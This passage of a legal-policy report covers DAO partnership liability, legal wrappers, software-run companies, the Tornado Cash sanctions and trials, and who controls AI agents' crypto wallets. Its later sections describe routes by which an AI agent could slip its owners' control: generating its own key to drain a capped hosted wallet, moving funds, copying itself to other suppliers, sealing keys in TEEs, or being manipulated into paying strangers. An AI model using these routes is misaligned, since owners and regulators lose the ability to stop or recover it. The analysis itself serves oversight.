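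The firms had better arguments from partnership law. In California a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, and a partnership must buy out a partner who leaves. Anyone could buy or sell LDO on an exchange without other holders' consent. Chhabria answered that these are default rules, which partners can replace by agreement, even an oral or implied one. Since Lido's founders designed it to let people join by buying tokens, he could infer that they had agreed to admit partners that way. The firms also argued that each partner must have ultimate control of the business, but California law requires only a right to share in control.

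Chhabria then looked at what each firm had allegedly done:

- Paradigm had guided Lido's development and contributed to its research and code.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of LDO and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for a further sale of LDO to itself, and said it looked forward to being more active.
- Robot Ventures had taken part in a purchase of 30 million LDO with other buyers. Samuels's *Amended Complaint* (2024) asserted that its two founders had participated in the partnership, but it gave no example of their doing so.

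The judge dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures and kept the other three firms in the case. Their corporate form did not protect them, because California allows companies to be partners. Samuels did not have to sue every partner, and a firm that had to pay could seek contribution from any other partners it could find.

The case remains unresolved. In September 2025, the court ruled that the right to move the dispute to private arbitration had been lost through delay, according to *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, by Duane Morris lawyer Donoho (2025). That ruling, the latest reported, left open whether Lido is a partnership.

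### The Compound case

Compound is a lending service run by smart contracts and governed by holders of its COMP token. In December 2022, after COMP had lost most of its value, buyers of the token filed a class action much like the later one against Lido. Their *Complaint* (2022) named Compound DAO as a California general partnership, along with its founders, Robert Leshner and Geoffrey Hayes, and five firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm. The Block's *Compound DAO sued by plaintiffs who held only $100 in COMP tokens* emphasized the plaintiffs' small stakes, but a class action can combine many people's losses when separate lawsuits would not be worthwhile.

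The case went to William Orrick, the judge who had ruled against Ooki DAO. In September 2023 he allowed the case to proceed, finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the defendants had encouraged people to buy COMP. He left the extent of each defendant's liability to be decided on evidence.

Andreessen Horowitz answered the complaint, filed counterclaims and exchanged evidence before asking for arbitration under a clause in the user agreement of Coinbase, the exchange where one plaintiff had bought her tokens. In *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (October 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the firm had given up any right to arbitrate by litigating for twenty months. It added that the firm had no such right to begin with, since it was not a party to Coinbase's agreement and the claims did not depend on that agreement. The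 court did not consider the partnership claim in this ruling, the latest reported in the case.

### How much participation makes a partner

Burns counted every token holder as a partner, but the theory before Chhabria covered only those who could take a meaningful part in running the DAO. The difference would determine whether someone who bought ten tokens as an investment and forgot about them counts as a partner. Chhabria left the question open, writing that evidence might show a partnership made up of the founders alone, or one that included everybody who had voted or held LDO.

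Qureshi reports in *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions* that Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, warned after the Lido ruling that even posting in a DAO's forum could now make someone liable. The ruling does not go that far. Each of the firms that stayed in the case had allegedly bought millions of dollars of tokens or actively shaped the DAO, and Robot Ventures left the case because buying tokens alone was not enough for liability. But Jennings had reason to worry about later rulings, because Chhabria did not settle how much involvement makes someone liable, and partnership law sets no minimum stake.

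DL News carried the opposite view, that the ruling only let the lawsuit continue and set no precedent. But once a lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs can obtain the defendant's documents and the defendant faces pressure to settle, so a firm can spend heavily before a court decides whether it was a partner.

Donoho reports that in February 2025 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the operator of a decentralized exchange accused of selling unregistered securities. The court reasoned that merely writing smart contracts that others used to trade did not make the operator a seller. No one asked the court to treat voting token holders as the operator's partners. A plaintiff may therefore have a better claim against people who govern a protocol than against people who wrote it.

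### Forms that protect members, and their price

Partners can avoid this kind of liability by choosing another legal form, as both Burns and Chhabria pointed out. Lawyers call these forms "legal wrappers", and Duane Morris' *The DAO Liability* (2024) predicted that the Lido ruling would increase demand for them. Several states have written laws to provide them, and Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming. Wyoming offers two forms.

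The first, available since 2021, is a version of the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose members normally risk only what they put in. A DAO that wants it must file public papers, put "DAO" or a similar label in its name and keep a registered agent in Wyoming to accept legal documents on its behalf. It must also publish an identifier for the smart contracts that help manage it, and those contracts must be changeable under the statute. If the DAO approves no proposal and takes no action for a year, it dissolves.

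Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, in 2024. It needs at least 100 members who have joined by agreement for a common nonprofit purpose. It doesn't have to register with the state, which suits groups whose members come and go by trading tokens. A DUNA can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they are members. It may run a profitable business, but it must spend the proceeds on its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. It can pay people reasonable amounts for work, including voting.

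CityDAO, which bought 40 acres of land in Wyoming, was an early user of the LLC, but large DAOs have shown more interest in the DUNA. Nouns, a DAO that auctions a cartoon image each day and votes on how to spend the money, was among the first to become one. Uniswap, whose protocol is one of the largest decentralized exchanges, followed in September 2025. Its token holders set aside UNI tokens worth about $16.5 million for back taxes and legal defence, which indicates how much it can cost a DAO with a large, informal treasury to become a taxpayer. Other DAOs, including the Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable names for crypto addresses, use foundations in the Cayman Islands to sign contracts and hold property.

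A wrapper protects members only from liability that comes with membership. Anyone who personally commits fraud or carelessly loses users' money can still be sued. Converting a DAO now would not normally cancel existing partnership debts. Courts have rarely tested the DUNA. California's partnership statute favors it by providing that an association formed under a different kind of statute is not a partnership. But a plaintiff might still argue that a DAO whose members mainly wanted their tokens to rise in price had no nonprofit purpose and so never qualified as a DUNA.

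A legal wrapper helps regulators because it gives a DAO a legal name and allows it to hold a licence and be served with a lawsuit without resorting to a chat box. Members give up some of the obscurity that made the DAO hard to sue in return for limited liability.

### A company with nobody in it

An LLC can own property and make contracts even though it has no mind or body, because its members or managers act for it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, asked what would happen if software took over their part. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he described a way to do it under existing law:

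1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the LLC must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The person resigns as a member, and the company continues without one.

The program would control a legal person without becoming one itself, and so could in practice own a bank balance, hire people or sue a customer. No legislature would have to approve this or even know about it.

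The last step poses an obvious problem because, under the model LLC statute that many states have copied, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answered that an operating agreement can override any of the statute's rules except those it lists as protected, and that this rule was not on the list. He also suggested that two LLCs could avoid the problem by each becoming the only member of the other, so that each would have a member, though not a human one.

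Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, accepted that this could work and thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where they would have an advantage over human competitors because nobody can imprison a program or deter it with the threat of prison. A company would also give the program an identity to trade under, so customers need not know they were dealing with a program. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions that earn registration fees compete for companies by setting few requirements.

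Critics point out that some statutes are less accommodating than the model one. In Delaware, the most popular state for American companies, an LLC dissolves when its last member leaves unless a new member is admitted, usually within 90 days. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written widely on AI, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to follow him. A judge does have good reason to hesitate, because an operating agreement is a contract among members and it is strange to let it bind a company after the last member has left. No court appears to have ruled on Bayern's reading.

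Company registries offer a weaker defence. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have made most small American companies report the people who own or control them, and a company with no such people would have had nothing truthful to report. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. States still require a registered agent and periodic fees, and they can dissolve a company that fails to meet these requirements. An AI agent with money could pay a commercial service to handle both.

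The dispute over memberless companies may matter less than it seems, because somebody who wanted software to run a company could remain its only member and never interfere. The company would then satisfy every statute, and the member would not normally owe its debts. But a court could still summon the member and order them to act, order the bank to hand over the company's money, or dissolve the company. In these respects, an AI agent that controls an LLC is easier to reach than one that has only a private key.

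### An AI agent with most of the votes

Suppose a DAO with no wrapper runs a lending service and has issued a million governance tokens. An AI agent's wallet holds 600,000 of them, and the agent votes on every proposal. Ben holds 250,000 and also votes. Several hundred people who have never voted hold the other 150,000. The DAO ignores warnings about a fault in its code, and users lose $2 million. They sue the DAO and everyone they can identify as a partner, and win. The treasury contains only $300,000, so the users still have $1.7 million to recover.

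The agent is not a partner, because only a person can be one, and the law's definition of a person includes companies and other legal entities but not software. A court would therefore look for whoever is behind the agent. If Maya set it up, paid for its tokens and can take them back at any time, the court would most likely treat the agent as her tool and its votes as hers. Under Burns's approach, owning the tokens would be enough to make her a partner. Under the narrower theory in the Lido case, the users could point to her control of a majority of the votes, though Maya might argue that she never took part in the business herself.

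If Maya and Ben are the only partners, the users can collect the full $1.7 million from either, and whoever pays can claim contribution from the other. California law divides losses equally by default, at $850,000 each, but a court might infer from the DAO's design that the partners agreed to share losses in proportion to their tokens. Maya would then bear $1.2 million and Ben $500,000. If the passive holders count as partners too, Ben's share falls to $425,000, but to benefit he would have to find several hundred strangers and collect their shares.

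Now suppose Maya is anonymous and nobody can trace her. The passive holders might be partners, but they are also hard to find. Ben, who was outvoted every time he disagreed with the agent, could have to pay the whole $1.7 million. The users might also struggle to get the $300,000 from the treasury, because it pays out only after a vote and the agent has the majority. If they can't get it, they could try to collect that sum from Ben as well.

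Maya could have put the tokens in an LLC. The LLC would then be the partner, and the users could take everything it owned, including 600,000 tokens that were probably worth little after the loss. Her own savings would be safe unless she had done something wrong herself or the court decided the LLC was a sham. If she had resigned and left the agent in charge, as Bayern proposed, the users would have the same claim on the LLC's property but no member to question. They would also have to argue over whether the company still existed.

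Forming a DUNA would have changed the result for Ben. The DAO has enough human holders to meet the 100-member minimum, and would have qualified if it also had a nonprofit purpose. The users could then claim the $300,000 from the association, but neither Ben nor the passive holders would owe the remaining $1.7 million merely because they were members. The users would lose that amount unless they could show that somebody was personally at fault.

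## Code that nobody can switch off: the Tornado Cash cases

Ooki DAO's token holders could have stopped their protocol because they controlled its administrator keys. The developers of Tornado Cash, a privacy service on Ethereum, gave up that kind of control in 2020, after which nobody could change or remove the main part of the program. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash anyway in August 2022. The program kept running, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury exceeded its powers. But the sanctions drove away most users and many of the firms that process Ethereum transactions, and courts in the Netherlands and the United States convicted two of the developers.

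### A mixer without an operator

Anyone can read a blockchain, so a stranger who learns that an address is yours can look up its other payments. Mixers offer some privacy by pooling many people's money. Tornado Cash's main contracts, known as pools, each accepted deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether, and later paid the same amount to an address the depositor chose. Observers could see every deposit and withdrawal but could not easily match them. This works only if many people use the same pool, because a withdrawal from a pool with a single depositor can easily be traced to that person.

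The appeals court's ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) describes both lawful and criminal uses of Tornado Cash. One man used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers such as Tornado Cash in 2022 was linked to laundering.

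At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty contracts, including the pools, were immutable. The developers then announced a DAO with a token called TORN. Its holders could vote on new projects and some optional features but had no power over the pools. One optional feature was a register of relayers, independent operators who handled withdrawals for a fee. The register's contract could still be changed, and it passed part of the relayers' fees to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens.

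### The sanctions of August 2022

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organizations that Americans may not do business with. On 8 August 2022 it added Tornado Cash's website, 37 of its smart contracts and an address for donations. In November it replaced these entries with a list of 53 addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organized through its DAO. According to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee et al., 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, OFAC had never before sanctioned a smart contract that worked without a custodian.

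OFAC had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier. Blender's users had to trust an operator with their bitcoin, and *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that the sanctions stopped Blender from providing its service. Tornado Cash's pools went on accepting deposits and paying withdrawals. Americans with money in the pools now needed an OFAC licence to withdraw it legally, while the hackers could still withdraw theirs.

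### Why the court said the contracts were not property

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over the sanctions. A trial judge in Texas ruled against them in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The main statute behind the sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, held that the immutable contracts were not property.

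Willett began with the ordinary meaning of "property" as something a person can own. An owner can normally control property and keep others away from it, but nobody could control the pools or keep others away from them. The Treasury replied that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything on the regulation's long list, from bank deposits to patents, is also something a person can own. He then rejected the Treasury's claims that the pools were contracts or services.

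A legal contract is an agreement between at least two parties, and Willett found only one, the user. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. The developers of Tornado Cash had no such control over the pools and could not keep North Korea out even if they wanted to.

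Willett relied on a dictionary definition under which a service involves human effort. The pools were code that did nothing until a user made a deposit or withdrawal, so he classed them as tools for providing a service. This is the weakest part of the opinion, since people pay for many automated services without asking how much effort went into them. But the result did not depend on it, because Willett had already concluded that nobody could own the pools.

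The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction, and its ruling did not protect contracts that somebody can still change. Americans still could not lawfully deal with the Lazarus Group, through a pool or otherwise, because it was already under sanctions. Congress can also amend the statute that the court interpreted. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology beyond OFAC's reach and said that it was up to legislators to fix them.

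The decision gives developers a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that a DAO may have to keep its contracts changeable to qualify for a legal wrapper, and that this may expose those contracts to sanctions. Wyoming's DAO company law requires changeable contracts. A developer who chooses immutability can no longer repair faults or obey a court order.

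### The end of the sanctions

The Treasury chose not to appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), a law firm's note. The department told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It described the removal as an exercise of its "discretion" in view of novel legal and policy issues, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). The removal covered the website and the contracts, but Roman Semenov, one of the developers, stayed on the list as an individual, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

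The Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot because the users already had everything they could win. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, another law firm's note, reports that the users objected and asked for a judgment. A judgment mattered because the Treasury had removed the name at its discretion and might later put it back. In April 2025 the trial judge sided with the users and barred the Treasury from enforcing the designation.

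### The developers on trial

Prosecutors charged the people who had made the pools, so they did not need to show that anyone owned them. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions began. In August 2023 US prosecutors announced charges against Semenov and the third developer, Roman Storm.

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It found that about $1.2 billion in criminal money had passed through Tornado Cash. Pertsev argued that he could not have stopped this because the contracts ran by themselves. The judges replied that the service worked as its makers had designed it, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one. The court therefore held the contracts' immutability against Pertsev, although the Treasury had lost the American case because of it. In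 February 2025 a court let him leave prison with an electronic tag while he prepared his appeal.

Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors said he had done much more than publish code. They said he and his partners ran the website most people used to reach the pools, hoped to profit from TORN, and carried on after learning that North Korean hackers were among their users. His lawyers answered that he never held anyone's money and could not keep criminals out of the pools. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

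Storm was convicted under a part of the statute that forbids transmitting money that the defendant knows to be the proceeds of crime, although the name of the offence suggests that he was punished for lacking a licence. Before the trial began, prosecutors had dropped the claim that he failed to register. The verdict therefore does little to settle whether a licensing rule can apply to the author of an immutable contract. In September 2025 Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him in October 2026 on the two undecided charges.

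The US government has been inconsistent about such cases. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said the department would not approve new charges of this kind over truly decentralized software whose developer has no control of users' assets. This policy did not end the case against Storm, and a later administration can withdraw it.

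Prosecutors have a simpler task when somebody operates the mixer. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The court considered whether the trial belonged in Washington and whether the forensic evidence reliably linked him to the service. Once the evidence identified him as the operator, he could not argue that an immutable program was responsible.

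### What the sanctions did to the users

Brownworth and colleagues collected every deposit and withdrawal in Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared the weekly averages before and after the announcement. Deposits fell from about 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Total transactions fell by 72%. The market value of TORN dropped by about 60% within days, and far fewer new addresses appeared each week.

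Users had lost the easiest ways to reach the service. The main websites went offline, much as the court later ordered for Ooki's, and some exchanges began blocking transactions involving the listed addresses. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, add that major wallets disabled the service or showed warnings. They studied three blockchains up to June 2025 and found similar declines on the two with weaker ties to the United States. They suggest that wallet companies use the same compliance software for all three.

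The two studies disagree about how much of the damage lasted. Cristodaro and colleagues report that transactions fell by more than 90% within a month and did not recover after the sanctions ended, and that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that the average balance rose after the sanctions in every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether. Money returned to that pool too in 2023.

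The New York figures are more reliable on both points. Cristodaro and colleagues report an average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions, which would total over 500,000 by August 2022. Their own table lists only about 202,000 through June 2025, so 3,800 looks more like a peak. The table also implies that the pools held about 148,000 ether at the end of that period, down from a reported 200,000 or more before the sanctions. That is a substantial loss, but much less than two-thirds. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) also reported a partial revival two years after the sanctions.

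Neither study shows how many of the missing users were criminals or how many people moved to another mixer. The studies also don't compare Tornado Cash with a similar service that was not sanctioned, so other changes in the crypto market may explain some of the decline.

### What they did to the firms that process transactions

Since late 2022, specialist firms called builders have assembled most of Ethereum's blocks, the batches of transactions that the network adds to the blockchain. Intermediaries called relays pass these blocks to the proposer, a validator chosen at random, which picks one to add. Builders, relays and proposers can each leave out transactions that involve a listed address.

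Wahrstätter and colleagues found that over two months in late 2022, firms that intended to comply with the sanctions helped produce at least 46% of Ethereum's blocks. The average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose from 15.8 seconds in August to 29.3 seconds in November. Part of the increase came from a redesign of Ethereum in September, which also slowed other transactions. Despite the longer wait, users could still get their Tornado Cash transactions through.

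The filtering grew stricter a year later. Brownworth and colleagues tracked twelve large builders, which together produced about 79% of blocks. Several had regularly included Tornado Cash transactions until the trial judge upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to the ruling, which they say made the law clearer. But prosecutors announced the charges against Storm and Semenov on 23 August, and the study's before-and-after test cannot show whether builders stopped because of the ruling or because they feared arrest.

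After that, one of the twelve, Titan Builder, handled nearly all of the group's Tornado Cash transactions. It made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, which was enough to keep the pools usable, and the share of blocks containing such transactions rose over the period as a whole. Money does not seem to explain why some firms carried on, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees on average. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the motive was philosophical. Some firms may also have been outside the United States and seen no legal reason to stop.

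The contracts were somewhat easier to stop than their code suggests. Wahrstätter and colleagues proved that no blockchain of this kind can resist censorship if more than half of its validators refuse certain transactions. In the New York study, two proposers accounted for 40% of blocks, and both kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions. A government able to compel those two and a few others could have made the pools unusable without changing their code. The United States did not try, and OFAC never clarified whether the sanctions applied to validators.

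### Whether an AI agent would be easier to stop

The sanctions worked by making other people unwilling to deal with Tornado Cash, and an AI agent depends on other people far more than a smart contract does. An immutable contract costs its author nothing to keep running, because Ethereum's computers store it and its users pay the fees. A pool left unused for ten years would still work for the next depositor. An agent has to keep buying computing power, and usually access to a language model, so it stops when its suppliers refuse to serve it. Builders dropped Tornado Cash without an order addressed to them, and a cloud company that received a similar warning about an agent would probably act at least as fast.

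Most agents would also count as property under Willett's distinction. An agent on a rented server resembles the vending machine, because the company that owns the server can unplug it. Its coins look like property too, since the holder of the private key can keep everyone else from spending them. The Treasury would still have to show that a foreign person or country had an interest in those coins. That is easy if a foreign developer can take them back, but much harder if only the program can move them, a situation the court did not have to consider in *Van Loon*.

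The main counterargument is that an agent, unlike a contract, can adapt. Tornado Cash's pools will stay at the same published addresses for as long as Ethereum exists, which made them easy to list and filter. An agent can move its money to a new address within seconds, look for another supplier, or start a copy of itself elsewhere, as Qu and colleagues describe. Sanctions lists and the filters based on them take much longer to update. When OFAC added new Ethereum addresses to its list on 8 November 2022, Flashbots, a leading relay, did not update its filter until 10 November, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023).

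The fall in Tornado Cash's use is also a poor guide to how an agent would fare. A mixer gets worse as people leave it, so each departure gave the remaining users another reason to go. An agent that trades its own money or sells software needs customers or trading partners, but it does not need many of them in one place. Just as one builder kept the pools usable, one willing seller of computing power could keep an agent running. For now, an agent's need for constant supplies seems the more important difference, because it can change suppliers only if it can find another one and pay it.

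Developers of agents could face the same kind of prosecution as Pertsev and Storm. The Dutch court's reasoning would apply to a developer who released an agent and deliberately kept no means of stopping it. But Tornado Cash did what its makers designed it to do, whereas an agent might commit a crime its developer did not foresee. Storm's conviction required proof that he knew about the criminal money, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that a developer knew about the crimes of an agent that chose its own methods.

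An agent can also deploy immutable contracts, such as the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine. The scheme would go on taking deposits even if a cloud company switched off the agent the same day.

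## Who really controls an AI agent's wallet

An agent's coins stay on the blockchain after a cloud company switches the agent off, and anyone with the private key can still spend them. Stopping an agent therefore doesn't recover its money, and recovery depends on who can use the key. The four main arrangements range from having a person sign every payment to keeping the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that hides data and keys even from the machine's operator.

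| Arrangement | Who can stop a payment | Who can recover the funds | Who can stop the agent | Who can receive a court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person has the key and the agent only proposes payments | The person | The person | The person | The person |
| A company hosts the wallet and enforces spending limits | The company, or the user by setting limits | The user, and also the company if it controls the keys | The user, or the company whose server runs the agent | The user and the company |
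| The agent's software has the key, on a server its owner can shut down | The owner, by stopping the agent first | Anyone with a copy of the key | The owner or the server company | The owner, if known, and the server company |
| The agent's key is sealed in a TEE | Whoever runs the machine, by switching it off first | Nobody, unless the program allows it | Whoever runs the machine, and anyone with a built-in off switch | The deployer and the machine's operator, but neither can hand over the coins |

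A stablecoin issuer can also freeze its own tokens in any of these wallets.

### When a person signs each payment

In the first arrangement, the agent has no key. It might study the market and suggest selling two ether. The wallet software then shows the owner the amount and the destination, and no funds move until the owner signs. For a regulator, the owner is an ordinary crypto user who takes advice from an AI agent.

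The safeguard works only if the owner reads the requests. An owner who gets forty a day may start approving them out of habit, which in practice leaves the decisions to the agent. Waiting for approval also defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, a launch post for the exchange Coinbase, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) complain that agents can recommend a trade but get stuck "waiting for human approval at every financial decision point".

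### Wallets that a company hosts

Coinbase has released several products that remove the wait but keep some control. The first to rely on a TEE came out in May 2025. According to *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* (Cohler, Nickerson and Kim, 2025), a TEE on Amazon's cloud generates the key and signs with it, and not even Coinbase can see the unencrypted key. A developer logs in to tell the wallet what to sign, and can also restrict payments to approved addresses or limit their size. The TEE enforces these rules even if somebody steals the login details.

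Agentic Wallets followed in February 2026 and let a user cap what an agent spends per session and per transaction. The language model has no access to the key, so a stranger can't trick it into revealing the key. According to Coinbase's documentation, a user logs in with a code sent by email, and the company checks every transfer against US sanctions lists before it reaches the blockchain. This check would stop an agent from sending money to a listed address, even though the blockchain itself would accept the payment.

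Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, connects an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to the user's exchange account. The assistant can trade crypto and derivatives, either from the main account or from a separate portfolio where it cannot see the user's other holdings. Coinbase compares this to "giving a gift card rather than handing over your bank account". But at launch users could not set a maximum trade size or a spending limit, though the company promised to add both later. The comparison was therefore fair only for users who put a limited sum in a separate portfolio.

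These products differ in what a court could obtain. An exchange account is custodial, so a court can order Coinbase to hand over the coins. Reppel and Nickerson describe Agentic Wallets as non-custodial, although the keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. Coinbase can refuse to process a payment from such a wallet, but if it cannot read the key, it may be unable to send one itself. A court might then ask whether the company could change the program inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

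Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, divides control more explicitly. Its *Agent Wallets* describes a key split into two shares, both needed to sign. Circle cannot move the money without the user's authorization, and it screens transfers for sanctions before they go out. A court could order Circle to block a payment, but would need the user's cooperation to collect the coins through the wallet.

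Hosted limits apply only to money that stays in the hosted wallet. Suppose Lena puts $5,000 in one, caps spending at $200 a session and runs one session a day. Her agent can also run code, so it can generate its own private key. If Lena has not restricted the wallet to approved addresses, the agent could send $200 a day to its new address and empty the hosted wallet in 25 days without breaking her spending cap. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* also offers key export, and an owner who exports a key can sign payments elsewhere, without Coinbase's limits or checks.

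### How x402 payments work

Many of these wallets can pay through x402, the standard that lets a website charge for a single request. Cloudflare's guide *x402* describes the steps. Suppose an agent is buying a market report that costs two cents. Its software requests the report, and the website replies with error code 402, the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the software repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The website checks the payment, settles it on the blockchain and sends the report.

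Most websites leave checking and settling payments to a facilitator, a service that connects them to the blockchain. Cloudflare notes that the facilitator never holds the money, because it only passes on a payment that the buyer has already signed. A facilitator could refuse to pass on a payment, but the website could then use another facilitator or connect to the blockchain itself.

Circle describes x402 as a way for buyer and seller to negotiate a payment. The standard does not specify how the buyer makes the payment or who holds the buyer's key. Because the buyer needs no account with the seller, a payment that a person approved looks much the same to the seller as one from an unsupervised agent. To refuse unsupervised agents, a seller would need information that x402 does not require.

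Coinbase created the x402 payment standard in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) opened a separate body to run the standard, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard and Google. Coinbase counts more than 100 million x402 payments through its own platform. That count may include payments by people and ordinary programs, so it does not measure how much agents buy.

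### Keys on the agent's own server

A developer can instead store the key on the server where the agent runs. The developer can then usually log in and copy the key, move the coins or stop the program. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent like this may earn more than it spends and still depend on one host, so shutting down the server disables it regardless of its balance.

Developers also want to keep their access so they can collect the profits. Qu and colleagues describe two ways to share an agent's income. The agent and the developer can use one wallet, which lets the developer leave the agent without funds by withdrawing the money. Or the agent can have a private wallet for its running costs and pass part of any surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. They expect such designs to appear before fully independent ones. That would help regulators, who could look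 for the developer collecting the income.

An owner can lose control of an agent's coins if the agent can read the wallet's key, because it can then send them to an address the owner does not know. A stranger might also persuade the agent to reveal the key, and could then spend the coins even after the owner shut down the server. If the only copy of the key is on the server and the hosting company wipes the server, nobody can ever spend the coins, not even fraud victims who have won them in court.

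### Keys that even the deployer cannot extract

In the last arrangement, a program starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), generates its own private key there and publishes only the address. The processor isolates the program's memory from the rest of the machine, so the operator cannot read the key. The processor can also issue a certificate that identifies the program it is running. An outsider can compare the certificate with the published code and check that the code contains no command to reveal the key or obey an owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a design project that imagines agents outliving their owners, sets out the strict principle that nobody, including the deployer, can extract the key, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place.

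Keeping a wallet's keys in a TEE does not by itself make an agent independent. Coinbase's hosted wallets keep keys in a TEE, but the program inside signs what an authorized developer tells it to sign. In a sealed agent, the program signs only the payments the agent chooses. To find out who controls a sealed wallet, a regulator would have to examine this program, and could do so only if someone had published the code.

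A developer can also seal an agent's keys for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose X account passwords and Ethereum wallet key were created inside an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE). No developer could act as the agent while it ran, but a timed release let people regain access later. A law could require every sealed agent to have such a release, although an anonymous developer might ignore it.

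### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to run sealed agents in public. Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network, a company that provides TEE servers, launched it on 25 December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months, reading 17,214 posts by its first agent, tracing payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewing two of the developers.

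Each agent used a language model and created its own X login inside a TEE, which also protected the key to its wallet. It issued a joke token, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. The agent could produce offspring if its token reached a total value of $500,000. If it didn't do so in time, for example within 14 days, the program was supposed to delete the agent and put any remaining money in a common fund. By 18 May 2025, only the first agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

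The project's rules limited people to watching, trading the tokens and suggesting changes, but in practice they did more. Automated traders ruined the early launches by buying up new tokens the moment they went on sale, and the developers rewrote the launch software twice in response. The developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent. X could suspend the agents' accounts, and it required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. Hu and Rong call these "stacked veto points" because companies and people at several levels could each stop an agent even though they could not read its key.

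Outsiders could influence the agents without any such power. The agents stored replies from other users and drew on them when writing new posts, so some users repeated an insult until an agent began to use it. Sealing a key does not prevent this. If an agent also uses its memory to decide on payments, a stranger might persuade it to send money, and the TEE would sign the transfer.

Later accounts have made Spore.fun sound more independent than it was. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites it as an example of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu is also an author of the earlier paper, which reports the kill switch. The design may well have kept people from taking an agent's key, but they could still stop the agent.

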